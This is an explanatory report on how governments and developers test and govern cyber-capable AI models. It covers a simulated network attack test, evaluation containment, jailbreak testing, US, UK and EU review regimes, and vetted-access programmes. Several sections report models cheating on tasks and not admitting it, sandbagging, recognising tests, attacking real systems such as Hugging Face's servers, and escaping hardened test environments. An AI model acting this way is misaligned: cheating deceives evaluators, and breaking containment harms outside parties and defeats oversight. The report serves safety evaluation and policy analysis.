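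Some of the network's protections were also weaker than the word "hardened" suggests. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login secrets, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, so it was at least ten weeks out of date when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked it in November. That delay is realistic for many organisations, but a company that patches quickly would have been a harder target.

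On the other hand, the network lacks the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company and often give attackers a way in.

With their safeguards off and access to internal services, both Astra models could reliably take over one small, carefully designed Windows network that nobody was watching. This does not show that a member of the public could do the same with the released product. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust, because Sol also had its safeguards off and still failed every time.

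The test may also understate some of the danger. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that better software around the models or a person steering them could improve their results.

### Cheating

A model may also get a high score by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut or workaround that a task forbids or was not meant to allow. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. AISI found cheating attempts in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time.

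AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent (67 runs) for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8 percent (37 runs) for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates count attempts, whether or not they worked, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its detection method may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large influence on how often it cheats.

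Cheating could have added up to 14 percentage points to GPT-5.4's success rate if every attempt to cheat had worked and nobody had checked. AISI therefore reviews the transcripts (records of what the models did) for all the capability results it publishes. In its cheating study, it also used another language model to flag suspicious runs, and estimated how many cases this monitor missed by testing it on cases staff had already identified. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published results include a successful cheat. CAISI has built a similar tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations.

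Evaluators should also report how they scored the runs in which they found cheating. Suppose a model solves four runs out of ten, one of them by cheating. Its score is 30 percent if the evaluators count that run as a failure, and 33 percent if they leave it out. They could also fix the task and repeat the run, which costs more but gives the model a fair attempt.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for this checking. The models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Checking takes time, and sometimes the result still can't be trusted afterward. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

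Cheating is harder to define on a range like Zero Energy, because the builders planted no route and every successful route is therefore unplanned. The evaluators can only judge a route against rules about which systems the model may attack, and they need to set those rules before the test.

A model could also deliberately perform below its ability and so score too low, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this only during tests, it would have to recognise that it was being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and took steps to conceal where it was, but the agent could still identify AISI by name. AISI has separately compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

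### Why the tests need containment

A capability test may combine a model that is skilled at hacking, disabled safeguards and a goal that the model pursues for hours. If the model goes beyond the limits of the task, it may harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In the summer of 2026, models under test at AISI and at AI companies took unauthorised action against real people and computer systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found that no real-world harm resulted in AISI's own case.

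AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, because human attackers have it. Its general security monitoring detected the activity, but AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. Some tasks were also misconfigured so that they appeared to have no legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to a mistake in an outside evaluator's environment, which gave the models internet access they should not have had.

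AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, and staff must justify any access they grant. It monitors evaluations while they run so that it can flag or block actions outside the task. It also now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

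The companies made changes too. Anthropic improved its containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline test environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these barriers, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. OpenAI could then fix the weaknesses, but the findings show that evaluators can't assume a barrier will hold just because experts designed it.

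In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for anyone running such tests. It recommends giving agents limited permissions and login credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards, which testers may have turned off.

Stronger containment can make a test less realistic. A human attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so a model without internet access may perform worse in the test than it would in a real attack. AISI is trying to build network controls that keep tests realistic. Results from before and after the summer of 2026 may not be comparable, because the models may have had different internet access.

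AISI calls its changes a first phase and has been checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the companies quickly locked down their systems but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. AISI also reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

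### Testing the safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do without its safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get harmful help from the model with them on. In a safeguard test, testers pose as malicious users and try to get around the model's refusals and filters, which is called jailbreaking. They may record how often they succeed, how much time and skill it takes, and whether one method works for many requests. The result applies to the particular product tested, including its filters and account rules.

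OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a user can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, a user would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may close the account before the tenth. To interpret a refusal rate, readers therefore also need evidence of how well the developer detects repeated attempts.

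How far a result can be trusted also depends on which attacks the testers tried. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work, but this is little evidence of how a model would handle jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Outside testers can look for new ones. Raconteur reports that a total of 1.8 million attempts were made to break the safeguards of 22 models that AISI had evaluated, and that every model proved vulnerable. AISI's testers also got past GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours.

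A government needs to test both a model's capability and its safeguards. Capability tests alone cannot distinguish a well-protected product from one that helps anybody who asks, and safeguard tests alone do not show how much damage a jailbreak could do. Weak safeguards matter little on a model that can barely hack, but even strong ones may not be enough on a model that can take over a company's network. The capability result also still applies if the model runs without safeguards, for instance because someone has stolen it.

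Testers also have to repeat safeguard tests for as long as the product is in use, because a result can become outdated as soon as the developer changes a filter or somebody discovers a new jailbreak. Once a model has broken into Zero Energy, later changes to its filters do not alter the finding that it is capable of doing so.

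## How test results lead to a release decision

A test result affects a model's release only when somebody compares it with a threshold and acts on the comparison. In the United States and Britain, the government's tests are meant to inform the developer, which makes the final decision. The European Commission has had the legal power to restrict a model since August 2026. Some developers also set their own thresholds.

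### A model's path through Executive Order 14409

Suppose an American company is training a hosted model called Heron and hopes to release it on 1 March 2027. Late in 2026, Heron starts solving hacking tasks that the company's earlier models failed. The company can choose to involve the government before release under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed in June.

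The company can first ask whether Heron is a "covered frontier model", even while the model is still under development, but it doesn't have to. Heron may still be designated if the company doesn't ask, because the order's benchmarking process applies to AI models in general. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that only the later step of handing over access is optional (Breaking Defense, 2026).

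The government then runs a classified benchmark on Heron. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for developing the benchmark, which measures only cyber capabilities. The order leaves a gap because it provides for government access to models that already count as covered, but the agencies need some access, or test results from the developer, to find out whether Heron is covered.

The NSA's director decides whether Heron passes the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The order sets no deadline for this decision, provides no appeal and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

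If the director designates Heron, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Under the order, this period comes before release to "other trusted partners", who get the model before the public does, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release. If the company wants its partners to have Heron for four weeks before the public does, they need it by 1 February, and the government needs it by 2 January to have the full 30 days. The order does not limit how long partners may have the model before its public release.

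The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. They might pick a bank, an electricity company and a maker of hospital software, since one purpose of early access is to protect critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

General release comes next, and the order does not require approval for it. Nor does the order prescribe any consequence for even a very high benchmark score. If officials found a way around Heron's filters, they could ask the company to wait, and the company could fix the filters, restrict some features or go ahead with the release anyway. Under the final clause of section 3, nothing in the section may "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

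An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a new statute or an existing one, which the order does not invoke. The government could still use other powers, such as export controls, against a company that ignores officials' concerns. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

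### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework for carrying out these steps. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. An unnamed official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, and the White House went through it privately with companies the next day.

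The White House had still not published its testing framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from reporters' anonymous sources, who attended the August meetings or heard about them.

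Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. "National security risks" is broader than the order's "advanced cyber capabilities", so it is unclear whether a model without such capabilities could qualify. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

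During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage is more informative, since further training can change what a model can do, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick jointly lead the review, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

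NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in late August that the agency wanted access to all the models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say whether any developer had submitted an unreleased model, so his remarks do not establish that the programme was fully running. Defense One also notes that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks.

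The framework excludes open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This is a serious gap, because testing before release matters most for models that cannot be recalled. The framework could hardly have covered the leading Chinese open-weight models, since it depends on developers' cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy made this point in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), calling the framework the wrong tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. But American developers of open-weight models might have cooperated, and the framework leaves them out too.

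The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress before the framework was complete, identified three other ways dangerous models could escape review. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The third is plausible for a model like Heron, because a demanding new test can take months to build, as Zero Energy did.

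Funding is another weak point. The order relies on funds that Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as the benchmark. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the order's vulnerability clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. A benchmark also needs continued funding, because testers must keep replacing tasks that models have learned to solve.

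### What became of CAISI's agreements

Before the order, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models for testing before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect new directions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The developers also supplied versions of their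 models with weaker safeguards.

The spy agencies and the Commerce Department already disagreed about who should do this work, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A week after President Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

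Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep testing and to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supports a role for the NSA but argues that published findings help other researchers. He cites CAISI's reports, which warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese DeepSeek models they might otherwise have adopted.

By November the body had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), added that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

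The developers' agreements may still be in force, but it is unclear how they fit with the new framework. A company such as Google could in principle face two tests, one under its agreement and one under the order, run by different testers for different purposes.

### The British and European designs

| Design | Who triggers the test | Who sees the result | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
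| US executive order | The developer, by asking for a determination; possibly the NSA on its own | The agencies, and the developer "as appropriate" | The developer; the government only through other powers |
| UK testing by AISI | The developer, by giving access before release | AISI and the developer, and the public if AISI publishes | The developer |
| EU AI Act | The developer, which has a duty to test; the Commission can also run its own evaluation | The developer and the Commission | The developer, or the Commission by ordering restriction or withdrawal |
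| Company thresholds | The developer | The developer, and others if it chooses | The developer |

AISI can test any public model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release or without its safeguards. Developers cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, agreed in a 2025 memorandum of understanding with the British government to share more technical information with AISI. A developer that disliked AISI's findings could refuse access to its next model.

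AISI's influence comes mainly from publishing its findings. It published the Zero Energy results 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and it disclosed its own setup error. Customers and other governments could then judge the result for themselves, which they can't do with the NSA's classified benchmark.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Training compute is easier to check than hacking skill, but it is a cruder measure of danger. A smaller model could be good at hacking, so the Act also lets the Commission designate models on other grounds.

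Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a launch, so a developer can release a model and face an investigation later.

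There is disagreement about how far these powers extend to a developer's internal tests. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside systems during testing, the Commission asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. The Act does exclude research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

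The Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape well. This weakens the opposing argument that the exclusion does not cover such testing, and so does not cover a model that breaks into a real company's servers. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale but might have no power over the riskiest experiments with its unreleased successor. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

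### OpenAI's thresholds and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

A model reaches "Critical" if it can build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

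A model that OpenAI rates High might let a criminal group attack far more companies of the kind it already attacks. A model rated Critical could, on its own, break into systems that such a group could not breach before. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development too if the model is Critical. It first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating.

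On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also isolated its test environments, restricted network access and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions.

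OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. In tests led by experts, Astra had built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web page, the exploits escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The rating delayed Astra but did not prevent its release. OpenAI said it had held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Some of the disruption came from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release Astra. It planned to give a small group of testers the most advanced cyber features first, then extend them to more defenders through a programme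 called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI set the threshold, interpreted the tests and decided the safeguards were good enough, so outside evidence is an important check. Irregular concluded that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, which suggests the model was less capable than its rating implies. The threshold's definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

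Other evidence about Astra's behaviour is less reassuring. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's own simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests differed, so both results may be correct, but a release decision based only on OpenAI's tests would not have taken into account the attacks AISI found.

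At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments with the White House that include independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes the approach as self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Audits could show whether a company followed its own rules, but the company would still decide what to do about a bad result.

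### Whether the benchmark should be secret

The main argument for a secret benchmark is that it is harder to game. Heron's developer might want to avoid designation and the delay that comes with it. If it knew the tasks, it could train Heron to fail them while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. A developer that wanted to advertise a strong result could train its model on the answers. Published tasks could also end up in training data by accident. Attackers could learn from them too, especially if the tasks involved real zero-days or showed which techniques American defenders considered hard to stop.

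Outsiders cannot check the NSA's test result. If the agency tested a dangerous model with too few tokens or poor tools, it could miss the danger, and no independent researcher could point out the mistake. The NSA also has an interest in designating models, because designation is the basis for the 30-day access and the agency wants access to as many models as possible.

Developers have trouble planning for a threshold they do not know. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to learn early whether their models were likely to qualify. Heron's developer needs to know whether to allow two extra months before launch. It can ask for a determination during development, but the answer may change as training continues.

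The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, as it usually would with a federal standard. The firm adds that a foreign developer may hesitate to give its model to an American intelligence agency, and that the developer's government may object.

The NSA could address these objections without publishing its tasks. It could disclose how many attempts and tokens each model gets and whether the model's safeguards are off, none of which would reveal any answers. The threshold is harder to disclose safely, because a developer that knew it could aim just below it. The rules for taking part should be easier to disclose, since the White House has acknowledged that the framework is not classified.

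Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies on 1 September for the framework's text, the names of participants and the criteria for access. Its *Complaint* (2026) explicitly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold from this request. The group argues that companies left out of the framework cannot know why, and that independent evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for failures like the Hugging Face break-in. The secrecy may also reduce participation. Industry figures worried that companies without a briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

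The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the benchmark without making it public. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

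This would address the risk of technical mistakes better than the concern about the NSA's own interests, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The extra assessment would also take time, which matters if the whole review must fit into 30 days.

The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional water company could then see whether it qualified for early access to Heron and what it would have to show, without learning anything about the benchmark.

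## How vetted-access programmes admit and monitor users

Executive Order 14409 does not specify how to choose trusted partners, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been choosing users for their most cyber-capable models since early 2026. Both companies use vetted access, which limits a model or its less restricted features to users who have been checked. OpenAI started with identity checks and within ten weeks announced places for thousands of people, while Anthropic started with roughly 50 organisations that it had picked itself.

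### The idea of differential access

Both programmes resemble "differential access", a strategy that *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had already proposed. The strategy involves shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. The paper criticises developers for restricting a capability because somebody could misuse it, without considering which defenders could use it safely. A capable state could still steal a model, build its own or use an open-weight one. Defenders without access would then face attacks they could not prepare for, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

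The proposal describes three levels of restriction. Under "promote access", a developer makes low-risk capabilities widely available and may pay defenders to adopt them. Under "manage access", it checks users and unlocks more capabilities for those it trusts more. Under "deny by default", it gives the model to only a few defenders, because the model could, for example, give a small criminal group the hacking power of a state.

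To choose a level, the developer first rates the model's skill in each area of hacking from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state's hackers). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at avoiding detection and 5 at finding vulnerabilities is rated 5. The developer then considers how safely each defender could use the model and how much harm a successful attack on that defender would do.

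An organisation's importance can favour giving it access while its weak security counts against it. The maker of a major operating system is important and has the staff to use a powerful model safely. A water utility is important too, but it may have one IT employee and weak passwords, so an intruder could end up using its access. The proposal therefore suggests helping such organisations through security companies that already serve them.

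One of the proposal's example schemes gives many vetted researchers monitored access to exploit-writing features, much as OpenAI's programme does. Another is a small "rapid response force" of organisations whose software many others depend on. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that their 2025 proposal named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as candidates for this force, and that all three became Glasswing partners.

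### Five choices in any scheme

Anyone who sets up a vetted-access scheme has to make five choices, and there is a good argument for each option.

| Choice | Stricter option | More open option |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to admit | A short list of organisations whose software many people use. There are few users to watch, and each repair protects many others. | Anyone with legitimate security work. Small defenders get help too, and nobody has to rank who deserves protection. |
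| How to verify them | Evidence of past work and background checks, which are hard to fake. | An automated identity check, which is fast and treats applicants alike. |
| What to unlock | Only finished results, such as a patch. The user cannot steer the model towards an attack. | Direct use of a model that refuses less. Users can do work that nobody planned for. |
| What to monitor | Prompts and answers, which show what the user is trying to do. | Only logins, timing and volume, which reveal less confidential information. |
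| When to revoke access | At the first suspicious sign, to limit the damage. | After a person has reviewed the case, to spare defenders whose work looks like an attack. |

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an independent body could accredit security experts, so that the developer doesn't have to verify them itself. This would also help when an applicant competes with the developer.

Monitoring is difficult because a defender's prompts may describe unfixed flaws in its network or contain customers' data. Anyone who stole the developer's logs could use them to plan attacks. *Asymmetry by Design* discusses technical remedies, such as secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor where software can analyse data without exposing it to the rest of the computer. It also warns that competition could weaken monitoring, because customers may prefer a developer that keeps less of their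 data.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its pilot on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to break in. Filters that stopped attackers had also been stopping these programmers. OpenAI therefore let individuals prove their identity through an automated check and invited some researchers and teams to apply for more permissive models. It also committed $10 million in usage credits to defensive work.

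On 14 April, OpenAI announced that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It added higher tiers for users who provided more evidence that they were defenders. Users in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

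OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it can increasingly automate. But it cautiously released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might restrict access where it could see little of how the model was used, for instance when a customer wanted OpenAI to keep no data.

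In May, OpenAI demonstrated the difference between the access levels with a published flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote one and a vulnerable practice server to test it on, but would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the Cyber version was trained mainly to be more permissive, not more skilled.

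A model can't easily tell whether a user has permission to attack a website, so at its top access level OpenAI relies much more on vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

### What applicants tell OpenAI and what they agree to

On the application form, an organisation identifies itself and a contact person, describes its relationship with OpenAI and explains how it intends to use the model. The person who submits the form then shows a government-issued ID and provides basic company details. The applicant must confirm that all the information is accurate and report any important changes. False information counts as a serious breach of contract.

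Approved customers may only do defensive work on systems they have permission to test. OpenAI still bans, among other things:

- unauthorised access and exploitation
- stealing passwords or data
- malware and destructive tools
- tricking people into giving up information
- evading detection, or moving from one machine to others in a network
- overloading a service so that it stops working
- helping sanctioned organisations or known malicious hackers

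The ban has exceptions for authorised testing, research and education, so a customer may analyse malware but not deploy it. Customers may not share their login details or resell access.

OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. If someone misuses a customer's login and a third party suffers a loss, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on liability does not apply. This gives customers a strong reason to control which employees use the model, although the financial risk may put off small organisations. In its current form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

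### Access for governments

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the US federal government at an event in Washington in April. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, and OpenAI was also working with state governments. The same week as the event, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, so that they could apply too.

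On 30 April OpenAI published a plan to extend the programme to federal, state and local government, including public health systems and emergency management. The plan also covers smaller operators such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*.

Under the government version's extra conditions, users may defend only government systems or infrastructure that a government has confirmed as needing protection, and OpenAI prohibits offensive operations. A contractor can use this access for an approved government task but not to protect its own offices or develop a product.

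### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products that included the trusted-access tiers, as CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* reports. In August, OpenAI reorganised the tiers into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research.

The gap between the two is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complied with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

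| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure whether the model answered, not whether its answers worked. Blue made almost no difference on this test because the model's own refusal training still applied after OpenAI removed the outer filters. Blue helps with tasks such as malware analysis and checking patches, but someone whose job is to write exploits needs Red.

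OpenAI has since tightened the rules for its strongest models. By late November, Blue did not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and it reduced them on GPT-6 Astra only if the user's organisation also had Red approval. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, so an independent researcher generally cannot use the less restricted versions of either model. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Red.

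OpenAI also leaves the reduced refusals off by default, even for approved customers. An administrator has to enable them for particular employees or projects, and they apply only to requests where the user has turned Daybreak on. Employees who don't do security work therefore keep the ordinary safeguards.

Organisations without approval can hire a firm that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which companies such as Accenture, IBM and NCC Group use the models for their customers, who never get access themselves. The firm agrees the limits of each job with the customer and checks the findings before anyone acts on them.

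### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a narrower approach with Mythos Preview. It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 outside launch partners: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could use the model on their own code and on open-source software.

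Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those run out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. At these prices, a search that reads 40 million tokens and writes 2 million costs $1,250, which a bank could easily afford but a volunteer might not. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

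On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Many work in fields that few of the first partners worked in, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by that date.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the common criterion is whether a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion favours code that many others depend on. This makes sense when places are scarce, because one repair to an operating system can protect everyone who installs the update.

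However, a water company that serves 50,000 people would score badly, even if an attack left all of them without water. Applying the criterion also requires knowing who uses a piece of software. The volunteer-written image library that the hospital in the earlier example relied on could be part of many products that nobody has counted.

Demand exceeded the number of places. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such projects.

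### Anthropic's move to tiers

In August, Anthropic began giving more customers results from its restricted model without access to the model itself. Its Claude Security product started using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan customers' code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly.

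Since 6 October, Anthropic has also offered direct access to Mythos models through its expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
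| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Glasswing members are moving to Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government.

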